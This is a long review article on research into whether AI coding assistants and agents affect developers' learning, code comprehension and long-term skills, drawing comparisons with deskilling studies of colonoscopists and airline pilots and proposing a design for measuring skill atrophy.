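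The sicpers.info blog post *Opinionated Read* makes the opposite claim about experience. Its author reads one of the charts as showing that AI made the least experienced participants much faster without making them learn less. But that group had only two people with AI and two without, and almost no difference between groups of two would be statistically significant. On average, people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The blogger also noticed that the numbers in the table of participants didn't add up, and Shen and Tamkin corrected typing errors in the table in a second version of their paper on 1 February 2026. The errors don't affect the total of 29.

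The participants were crowd workers who each received a flat 150 dollars and had no further use for Trio, so they had little reason to understand the library beyond what they needed to finish. One AI user said the time limit left less room than usual for building a mental model of the code. Developers who will have to maintain a program at work have more reason to read it, though those on a tight deadline may behave much as the participants did.

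In the first of Shen and Tamkin's four pilot studies, 35% of the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. They made the rule more explicit for the second pilot, which had 107 participants, but about a quarter still broke it. They then moved to another crowd-work platform, where they could record people's screens to check for AI use. In the third pilot, participants scrolled between quiz questions and worked out the answer to one from the code in another, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz over several pages. In the fourth, people without AI spent so much time on ordinary Python syntax that only 60% finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with AI, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial.

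The rule-breaking is unlikely to have created the main result. The recordings guard against it, and secret use of AI by the comparison group during the tasks would probably have narrowed the gap. The pilots are a reason for caution about the size of the effect. The fourth pilot, with only 20 people, found a d of 1.7 on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin expected a smaller effect in the main trial and planned for half that size. The actual effect was slightly less than half.

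Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it has little to gain from a finding that they get in the way of learning. Shen and Tamkin also registered their plan and marking scheme before the main trial and published annotated transcripts of the sessions. They did not name the platform or publish the full quiz, which sicpers.info criticises. The Next Web suggests that the study could serve as a pitch for "learning modes", settings in which an assistant tries to teach as well as answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer them. The six patterns, which are the weakest evidence in the paper, suit such a pitch much better than the quiz result does, because they imply that people who use AI in the right way can do so without learning less.

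### Later tests and similar trials

Participants took the quiz minutes after they finished coding, so their scores reflect what they noticed and could still remember. Skill is what remains some weeks later, when they need Trio for a different problem. The nearest thing to a replication also measured scores after two days. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 computing students at the University of New South Wales, who wrote three short C programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group wrote better programs, scoring 89% against 69%, but scored 41% against 53% on ten questions about the work, answered without the code in front of them. Two days later the figures were 39% and 52%.

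The effect was about as large as in the Trio trial, at roughly 0.7 standard deviations, and it did not fade over the two days. But the students answered the same questions both times, so the first quiz may have helped them remember. Some of the questions also asked about details of the programs they had just submitted, which is closer to knowledge of one program than to skill in C. Right after the session, 85% of the web-search group could recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT group had also spent about 16 minutes on the tasks, compared with 24 for the others, and may have learned less because they worked for less time. In the Trio trial the two groups took about equally long, so time on the task can't explain most of the gap there.

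Other trials have given mixed results. Bergh and Vassar mention an early study of people learning Python, in which AI help improved the learners' code but had no significant effect on what they remembered a week later. In a trial with 573 participants, reported in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The consultants did better on the tasks with ChatGPT, but there was no evidence that they were better at answering technical questions without it afterwards. This is a milder result than finding that they learned less than they would have otherwise.

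*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports several trials on arithmetic and reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in total. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. Giving up sooner could matter a good deal to a programmer working on a difficult bug, but the trials didn't test programming.

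Fan also describes a trial with the opposite result, in which Contractor and Reyes gave an AI assistant to some of 211 participants. Those with the assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once it was gone. These participants, too, had chosen how to use the assistant. Access to AI evidently doesn't harm learning in every setting, and the Trio result is best read as an estimate for people who are in a hurry and can get a complete answer whenever they want one.

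Many developers now work in roughly those conditions, but with agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave the developer even less to do. Participants in the trial had to move the assistant's code into the editor and run it themselves, whereas an agent does both and often fixes its own errors before anyone sees them. The prediction is reasonable, but nobody in the trial used an agent. Testing it would take a different experiment, such as one in which people build a website with an agent and then have to show that they understand it.

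## Experiments on whether developers understand code an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game, half of them with a coding agent. They then tested how well each student understood the code they had just submitted, whereas Shen and Tamkin's quiz was on Trio.

### The game and the two assistants

The game was a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn, and whoever fills a whole row or column wins. The students had 50 minutes to write the page's structure in HTML, the game's rules in JavaScript and the styling in CSS. Nobody told them that a test would follow.

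Balepur and colleagues randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their files directly, showed them its changes to accept or reject, and wrote a short summary of what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, answered only questions about syntax, and gave examples of only a few lines, so these students had to write the program themselves. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers used a restricted chatbot instead of no AI because people in a no-AI group often use AI anyway, as Shen and Tamkin found in their pilots.

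Everyone first took a 12-question quiz on web programming, and the two groups scored about the same. A Gemini model marked each finished game against 15 rules, and its marks agreed almost perfectly with one researcher's on a sample of 20 games. The agent users finished sooner, and their games followed more of the rules.

### Twelve questions about their own code

The students then answered 12 questions, three of each type, without seeing their code, except for any snippet included in a question. Another language model, GPT-5.2, adapted the questions to each student's program.

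| What the questions asked | Agent users | Chatbot users | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | below 0.001 |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

The four rows average 67% for the agent users and 84% for the chatbot users. Balepur and colleagues report an overall gap of more than 0.80 standard deviations (p < 0.002), which is large and unlikely to be due to chance.

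The widest gap is in recognising one's own code, where guessing would score 50%. This question is the weakest test of understanding, because both snippets do the same job. It may also have been easier for the chatbot users, because GPT-5.2 wrote the false snippet. A student who typed her own loop can probably tell it from a model's rewrite, whereas an agent user had to choose between two snippets that models had written. The researchers checked that outsiders couldn't pick the right answer by style, but outsiders don't know how the student writes code.

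The results on questions about purpose, such as what the function that draws the board was for, are harder to explain away. Agent users chose the right answer to these questions less than two-thirds of the time.

Agent users did as well as the others at predicting what a change would do. These questions may have measured general programming ability, which was about equal in the two groups, because a student could work out the answer from the snippet. For example, if the JavaScript looks for an element called "status" and someone renames that element, anyone who knows JavaScript can see that the display will stop updating, even without having written the game. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, but this is less likely because both groups got about a quarter of them wrong.

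Students who had done better on the web-programming quiz understood their code better, whichever assistant they used. Among chatbot users, these students also built more accurate games. Among agent users they did not, because nearly everyone's game was good. A teacher or manager could not have told from the agent users' games alone which students understood their code.

### Extending the game without the agent

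In the last part, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own game. All of them could now use only the restricted chatbot. If understanding the code matters for changing it, the agent users should have struggled.

Agent users did about as well as the others on a 12-rule checklist. After adjusting for quiz scores, they scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

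Balepur and colleagues explain the result as two effects that cancelled out. Agent users started from a better game, and students with a better first version tended to extend it more successfully. But agent users also understood their code less well, and students who understood less tended to do worse. In the researchers' statistical model, the better start added about 18 points and the weaker comprehension subtracted about 20. When they held the accuracy of the first version constant, the agent users' small advantage reversed, so the model predicts that an agent user will do worse than a chatbot user whose first game was equally accurate.

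That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Random assignment made the two groups comparable at the start, but it doesn't make agent users comparable with chatbot users whose games were equally good. Someone who got the game right largely by hand is probably a stronger programmer than someone who got it right with an agent, and would extend it better for that reason alone. A 12-question quiz only partly corrects for this.

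The unadjusted comparison better reflects what happens at work, where a developer who loses access to an agent still has the code it wrote. It showed no detectable harm in one round of small changes. But the agent users' JavaScript averaged only 125 lines, which a student can read in a few minutes. Poor comprehension should do more harm in a system of many thousands of lines, and the harm may grow each time somebody changes the code without understanding the previous change.

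### Which agent users understood least, and why students preferred the agent

On average, 79% of an agent user's prompts copied the task's requirements. The 25 students who did this at least once averaged 65% on the comprehension questions, while the nine who sometimes put the requirements in technical terms, such as by naming the HTML element they wanted, averaged 74%. How students reviewed the agent's changes mattered more. Six sometimes let changes through by sending another prompt without accepting or rejecting them, and averaged 62%. Seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, still below the chatbot users' average. Comprehension was also higher when the agent had written fewer lines and fewer comments.

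These habits may reflect skill rather than cause understanding. The students who reviewed file by file had also scored higher on the web-programming quiz than those who let changes through (71% against 60%). The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting habit, whereas people who asked for explanations in the Trio trial did well. With so few students, neither result is strong evidence about whether asking for explanations helps.

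The students preferred the agent even though they knew they understood less. Agent users rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings correlated with test scores. But agent users found their tool more helpful and said it took less effort, and one wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." When asked what they would want for a new task, even the chatbot users rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. The students took part for course credit and would never have to maintain the game, so they lost little by not understanding it.

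### Finding planted faults

Because of the restricted chatbot, it is unclear how either group would compare with people who had no AI at all. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) made that comparison in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, but with a chat assistant instead of an agent. Their 35 participants were a mix of students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with the assistant, and only read the description of a third task.

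The experimenter then planted faults in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, with four in each program the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the faults by reading. They found 88.5% of the faults in the code they had written by hand, taking an estimated 33 seconds per fault; 80% in the code they had produced with the assistant, at an estimated 42 seconds; and 66.9% in the ready-made solution, which they had never seen, at an estimated 87 seconds.

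Participants knew the code they had made with AI less well than code they had written by hand, but much better than a stranger's. The difference in speed between handwritten and AI-assisted code only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Some of the advantage of writing by hand might therefore disappear over a few months, as developers forget what they wrote.

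The assistant saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and searching for faults afterwards took only half a minute longer. For code this short, that seems worthwhile unless one of the missed faults proves expensive. Ten participants, including one who described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

Some experiments found no loss of comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. Copilot made them faster and helped them pass more tests, but their scores on questions about the application hardly differed (p = 0.59). The fixed order may have hidden a loss, because everyone had already spent half an hour working with the code before using Copilot. The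 questions were also mostly about the existing application, which Copilot had not written.

Oertel and colleagues describe another experiment, by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. However, a subgroup labelled "AI-steered" performed well only while they had AI, and had trouble explaining the code or applying what they knew elsewhere. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reviews a further experiment, in which people with AI and only a medium grasp of a system completed a task that similar people without AI did not. Experiments with 15 or 21 people can easily miss a moderate effect, so these don't contradict the larger studies, but they do make it unlikely that using AI always eliminates comprehension.

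### Experienced developers in a large codebase

Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied people and code much closer to ordinary professional work. Ten developers with an average of 6.5 years' experience used Copilot's agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a golf application of about 67,000 lines that none of them had seen. They had up to two and a quarter hours to build a series of forms for setting up tournaments. Performance was measured by how many of 136 automated tests their code passed. After each task, they explained their approach and how their solution worked. Three language models graded these explanations, checking the description of the solution against the developer's code. The explanations of the first two tasks gave a score out of 14.

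Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both performance and understanding. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, saying, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The four developers who did well on both measures passed about 105 tests on average and scored 10.8 for understanding, yet they spent only 1.5% of their time looking at source code. They watched the agent work for about a quarter of the session and often tried the application themselves. Developers can apparently learn enough to explain a solution without reading much of its code.

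How well the developers appeared to understand the code depends on how they were tested. Six of the 14 points were for describing how they had worked, and a correct account of the main mechanism earned most of the other eight. The same developers might have done badly if asked which of two snippets was theirs. But an interview tests understanding in Naur's sense better than a recognition question.

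The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding. It does show that an experienced developer can deliver a mostly working feature without being able to explain how it works. Developers in the half that scored lower for understanding asked the agent to check its own work in 22% of their prompts, compared with 15% in the other half. Only ten people took part, so this pattern should be tested in a larger study.

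Two other experiments compared agents with older kinds of assistant but didn't test comprehension. In spring 2025, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students who regularly used Copilot work for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order (*Code with Me or for Me?*, 2025). The researchers chose tasks, including fixing bugs in real software projects, that agents of the time couldn't solve by themselves. The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent (p = 0.02). Those who succeeded spent about 25 minutes of their own time with Copilot and half that with the agent.

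Afterwards, 55% of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, but this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants also said that their own programming mistakes had shown them where to look for faults. This fits the Trio trial, in which the group without AI encountered more errors and learned more.

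Students in Chen and colleagues' experiment tended to prefer their old tool, Copilot, to the agent, unlike those in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, where the alternative was a restricted chatbot. Copilot would write whatever code students asked for, and the chatbot would not. People may dislike losing the ability to delegate more than they like agents themselves.

Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, compared Copilot's question-answering mode with its agent mode among 24 developers learning an existing codebase. Agent mode cut average time per task by 61.7% but did not significantly improve correctness. With it, developers also moved from actively collaborating to passively supervising. Appelt and Glauben worry that this could erode skills, but they measured productivity, workload and behaviour, so their experiment can't show whether it does.

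### Performance just after people lose the assistant

Liu and colleagues tested unaided performance more directly than any of these programming experiments, but they used fractions and reading comprehension problems. In all three trials, the AI group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solution to every problem. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone answered three final problems alone.

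| Trial | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first trial overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could copy the AI's answers and stay in. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and six from the AI group, including the few who failed an attention check, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the repeat, they screened everyone with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading trial also screened people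 beforehand and still found a gap of 13 points, so the harm is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

In the repeated trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the last problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89%, well above the group without AI. Not using an available assistant is very unlikely to improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably stronger or more motivated to begin with, even though all the groups had done about equally well on the screening test's three easy problems.

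All three trials tested people immediately after they lost the assistant, so part of the drop may be surprise or irritation. In the repeat, people without AI also had a sidebar, with three worked examples, and lost it at the same point, so the change of screen alone can't explain the result. But losing examples they had already seen is a smaller shock than losing an assistant that could answer every question. A developer who loses access to her agent in an outage might work worse for the first hour and be back to normal by the afternoon.

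## Whether experienced developers lose skills they already have

A developer who still works worse a month after losing access to her AI agent has a more serious problem than one who struggles for an afternoon. To show that her skills have atrophied, researchers would need to test her without AI, let her delegate work to an agent for some months, and then give her a comparable test. The programmers in the Trio trial had never used Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose.

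Discussions of atrophy often cite that trial anyway. *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a June 2026 news feature in Scientific American, presents it as research into whether programmers are losing skills. Michels and colleagues, in discussing skill atrophy, quote a warning about junior engineers whose skills AI may have stunted, which is a problem with forming skills rather than losing them.

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that tested developers' unaided skills before and after months of delegating work to AI. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time but recorded their perceptions instead of testing their skills. Their work shifted modestly towards checking code. *Agents That Teach* (2026) calls skill erosion among developers who use agents "underexamined" and assumes it happens without measuring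 it.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after they had AI. Participants who asked the AI for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. Participants chose whether to ask, so asking for help may not have caused the worse results. Solving puzzles is also very different from working in a trade practised for years.

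### Doctors who used AI on some days

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they ran it on randomly chosen days. In the three months before the system was installed, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

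Lack of practice can hardly explain this, because the doctors were still doing hundreds of colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to an AI system become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. The doctors would then be making less effort rather than losing skill, and the effect might disappear if the clinics removed the system for good.

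The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics could then take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found alone a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, but the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they can't rule out that the doctors hurried as the clinics got busier.

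Chance probably contributed too. The clinic with the highest starting detection rate, 39.7%, saw it fall by 12 percentage points, and an unusually high rate tends to drop back even when skill hasn't changed. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop in detections. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

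*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) raises another, weaker objection, that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or fewer advanced ones, which would be surprising if they had really lost skill. But adenomas per examination did fall by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = 0.071), and advanced adenomas are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) had a better design for detecting a lasting loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma (Poland) or one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (Norway).

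| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary.

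The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a loss, though. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden some decline. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, unaided detection held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could also have hidden a decline.

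The closest parallel in software is reading a code change with an AI reviewer that marks suspicious lines. A developer who is used to the marks may search less carefully when there aren't any. The colonoscopy studies are much less relevant to developers who delegate writing code, because the doctors still did the examinations themselves.

### Pilots who let the computer fly

Cockpit automation takes over much more of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automatic systems one at a time. The pilots could still steer by their instruments reasonably well, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its on-screen guidance switched off.

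The pilots had more trouble when they navigated without the flight computer, which normally stores the route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. Only one pilot made no significant errors. Seven misjudged the point where a pilot must break off a landing, some by three nautical miles or more. They could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what had to happen next.

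The experimenters also made instruments fail and switched off the system that would have warned the pilots. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter failed, five of the 16 pilots did not compare it with the working ones, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of these pilots, so they can't show that any of them got worse. All 16 remembered considerable training in the older kind of navigation, and none still practised it. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that did have a baseline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots kept most of their ability to handle the controls, but their cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations, deteriorated significantly.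 Supervising an autopilot gives more practice than not flying at all, so the decline under automation could be slower.

Attentive supervision may help pilots preserve some skill. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), but this could also be because weak navigators find it harder to concentrate.

Other studies find that steering suffers too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual landing approach, and long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. But long-haul pilots both make few flights a month and use automation heavily, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, and could have missed smaller losses of accuracy.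 *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) also found that airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence, but it also had no earlier test for comparison.

Without a baseline, researchers can easily blame a break from work for difficulties it did not cause. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared three groups of eight pilots: those still flying, those who had been away for 6 to 12 months, and those who had been away for 12 to 24. The ability to gather, combine and estimate information seemed to fade more than the ability to plan or predict. Knowledge of how the automatic systems work also faded more than knowledge of the basic principles of flight. But half the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, and this was unrelated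 to how long they had been away.

If software development resembles flying, developers who delegate should lose the ability to track a program's state before they lose their command of syntax. They would notice that reset links had stopped working, but take longer to find out why. The analogy is loose, because writing code is mostly cognitive, unlike holding a control yoke steady. Accountancy is closer to software development because both are office work. Scientific American describes a 2018 study of accountants by Rinta-Kahila's team. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Forgetting a procedure after ten years without practice isn't surprising, and how fast people can relearn it matters more to an employer.

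### Whether reviewing depends on writing

Developers who supervise agents still review code, so losing the ability to write it would matter most if their reviewing suffered as well. The developer Christian Ekrem (2026) argues that it does in *If you stop writing code, you also get worse at reviewing it*. He imagines a jazz guitarist who stops playing and only instructs others, and an author who stops writing and mostly reads AI-generated prose. He expects the author's writing to decline, which is plausible but doesn't support his claim about reviewing. The equivalent claim would be that a guitarist who stops playing can no longer hear a wrong note, which is harder to believe.

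Ekrem gives an argument but no measurements. Some engineers at Anthropic report that their skills are fading, but people are poor judges of this. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not notice their own skill decay and often play it down. Lubold and colleagues found that pilots could be wrong about what they had done. A developer could also mistake boredom or low confidence for a loss of ability.

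For the claim to be true and to matter in practice, all of the following have to hold:

1. Developers who delegate write much less code themselves.
2. Their ability to write code declines as a result.
3. Reviewing needs some of the abilities that decline, such as working out what code will do without running it.
4. Reading and correcting an agent's code does not give them enough practice to keep those abilities.
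5. Tests, colleagues and AI reviewers do not catch the extra faults that they miss.

Only the drop in writing has good evidence, from the surveys of how much code developers hand to agents. The assumption about practice is the most doubtful, because developers who use agents may read more code than before, and people normally get better at what they do often. Ekrem replies that they aren't really reading half of it. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to read more carefully, which doesn't require anyone to write code.

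A stronger argument for the claim is that developers get slower feedback on their reviews of an agent's code than on code they write themselves. A developer whose own code fails often sees an error within seconds and has to find the cause. If she overlooks a fault in an agent's code, she may hear about it months later or never, so she can review badly for a long time without learning from it. In the Trio trial, the group without AI may have benefited from running into errors in this way, but the trial measured learning rather than the loss of existing skills.

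### Skills that developers may no longer need

Even if developers do lose skills, the loss may not matter. GPS has weakened people's ability to find their way, as Rinta-Kahila points out, but few drivers want to go back to paper maps. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes much further, arguing that agents can replace human code review. Part of its evidence is agents' progress on SWE-bench, a set of real reported problems from open-source Python projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them in early tests, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025. If agents become better reviewers than people, a decline in human reviewing skill would matter little.

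Agents have improved since then, but a high score on SWE-bench means only that the fixes pass the project's tests. Somebody still has to decide what those tests should check, and that decision can depend on facts the agent hasn't been given, such as whether nurses at a hospital share computers.

Reviewers would still need the debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding that the Trio quiz tested. They also have to notice what is missing from a change, such as a line that cancels a password-reset link after it is used. Better agents should reduce the need to trace code line by line. Debugging will probably matter for longer, since people will have to handle the failures that agents could not fix.

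### How to measure atrophy

Researchers could recruit developers with at least five years' experience of writing code by hand and randomly assign half of them to write a fixed share of their work by hand, perhaps a fifth, while the other half carried on as usual. Employers are more likely to agree to this requirement than to a ban on agents. Most developers with this experience already use agents, so a study that began now would miss any decline that has already happened, but it could still measure further decline or recovery.

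In another parallel from aviation, Volz (2018) studied how flight-planning skills decline in *Cognitive skill degradation*. In a related experiment, researchers randomly assigned people to plan flights by hand, with an automatic aid, or by alternating between the two, and had them repeat the task five times at two-week intervals. Lubold and colleagues cite this research as early evidence that automation may weaken the skills needed to plan a flight by hand.

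The test should give developers separate scores for writing a small program, predicting what a piece of code will do, finding planted faults in an unfamiliar code change, and diagnosing a broken system whose automated tests all pass. Everyone would do these tasks without AI, in a language they knew well before the study. They would also review a code change with their usual AI tools, because that is how they work. Each round would need new tasks of equal difficulty, and the graders shouldn't know who was in which group.

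Everyone should take the test twice at the start, because people often improve just by getting used to a test. They should then take it every three months for a year, and once more after they have all worked without AI tools for two weeks. A developer who recovers in those two weeks was only rusty, which is a much smaller problem for her employer than a loss that takes months to repair.

The study would have to be larger than most experiments on programmers so far. It would need about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If developers' initial scores correlate at 0.7 with their later scores, adjusting for the initial scores cuts that to about 90 per group. Some people will drop out, especially if they dislike working without AI, so the researchers should recruit more than that and check whether those who leave differ from those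 who stay.

If developers who delegate get worse at writing code but find as many planted faults as before, Ekrem is wrong about reviewing. If they also find fewer faults, while developers who still do a fifth of the work by hand do not, he is right. If both groups find fewer, either that much work by hand is not enough to protect their ability to review, or something else is the cause, perhaps careless reading.

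## Interviews and observed tasks on who makes the decisions

A developer may keep her skills and still leave the decisions to her agent. Feng and colleagues studied 20 software engineers in the United States and Canada in the summer of 2025 to find out who makes the decisions. Ten were juniors with at most a year of full-time work, and ten were seniors with at least five years.

The researchers first interviewed five of the seniors. Each broke a piece of his own work into steps and said which steps took judgement and what could go wrong if an AI did them. The seniors then rated the resulting scenarios, and the researchers built a debugging task from the highest-rated one. The task used an administrators' website that froze without showing an error. One of its three bugs sent certain addresses to the wrong place, another made the page redraw itself endlessly, and the third produced duplicate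 loading pages. The seniors thought that juniors would need intuition and careful observation to find such faults.

The ten juniors had 30 minutes to fix the site in Cursor. They could use its "Ask" mode, which answers questions about the code, or its "Agent" mode, which also edits it. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed a single bug and one fixed none. Afterwards the juniors wrote an account of the fault and talked about how they had worked. Each of the other five seniors then reviewed the code, prompts and written accounts of two juniors, whose names the researchers had removed.

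### What the company decides first

Feng and colleagues conclude that company rules and tool settings determine much of a developer's agency before her own preferences matter. Seven of the 20 participants could use only tools their employer had approved. Three senior developers said their companies didn't allow agents at all, while three other participants had to use particular AI tools regularly. Sixteen said their company actively encouraged AI use, and several described this pressure in ways the researchers interpret as a subtle loss of agency. A company's existing software also limits what developers can do with AI. One senior developer got a working method for training a model from an AI, but he couldn't add it to the codebase because it was incompatible with the company's build tools.

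The participants worked for many kinds of company, so such rules are very likely common. Feng and colleagues also say that policy constrains agency more than individual preference does, but they measured neither. Their debugging task suggests that developers still decide a good deal themselves. All ten juniors had the same tool, the same two modes and the same time limit, yet some handed the whole problem to the agent and others discarded its edits. A company can keep decisions with developers by banning agents, but if it requires agents, it still hasn't settled whether the developer or the agent decides details such as how long a password-reset link lasts.

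Deadlines may affect who makes the decisions as much as rules about AI do. Two junior developers who preferred asking questions switched to Agent mode during the task, and four said they wouldn't have used AI if they'd had much more time. A manager can therefore shift decisions to the agent by setting a tight deadline, even without mentioning AI.

### Juniors and seniors in unfamiliar code

Juniors and seniors described similar habits when working on code they knew well. They decided what to change, asked the AI for small edits and checked the result. One junior would use AI only for tasks they thought they could do themselves.

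The two groups worked differently in unfamiliar code. Seniors said they kept design separate from coding. They asked the AI for the pros and cons of a design, or for a diagram of how the parts fitted together, and then decided themselves. One preferred to ask it to show him the path through the code, because that sort of question leaves less room for a misleading answer.

The juniors swung between relying on the agent too much and resisting it. One, who relied heavily on Agent mode and fixed only one bug, compared working with agents to free fall. Another said that in a new codebase they trusted Cursor more than themselves. Three rejected the agent's sprawling edits and asked for a minimal change. Two of the three fixed every bug. The third, who didn't know JavaScript well, mostly asked questions about concepts, fixed nothing, and later thought they should have used the agent more. Refusing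 the agent's help did not give this junior control, because they lacked the knowledge to use their full authority over the code.

The comparison between juniors and seniors is weaker than it looks, because the researchers gave the juniors a task but mostly asked the seniors about their past work, which people tend to remember as more orderly than it was. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the two groups directly. Some seniors might have struggled as some juniors did if they had had half an hour to work on a frozen website.

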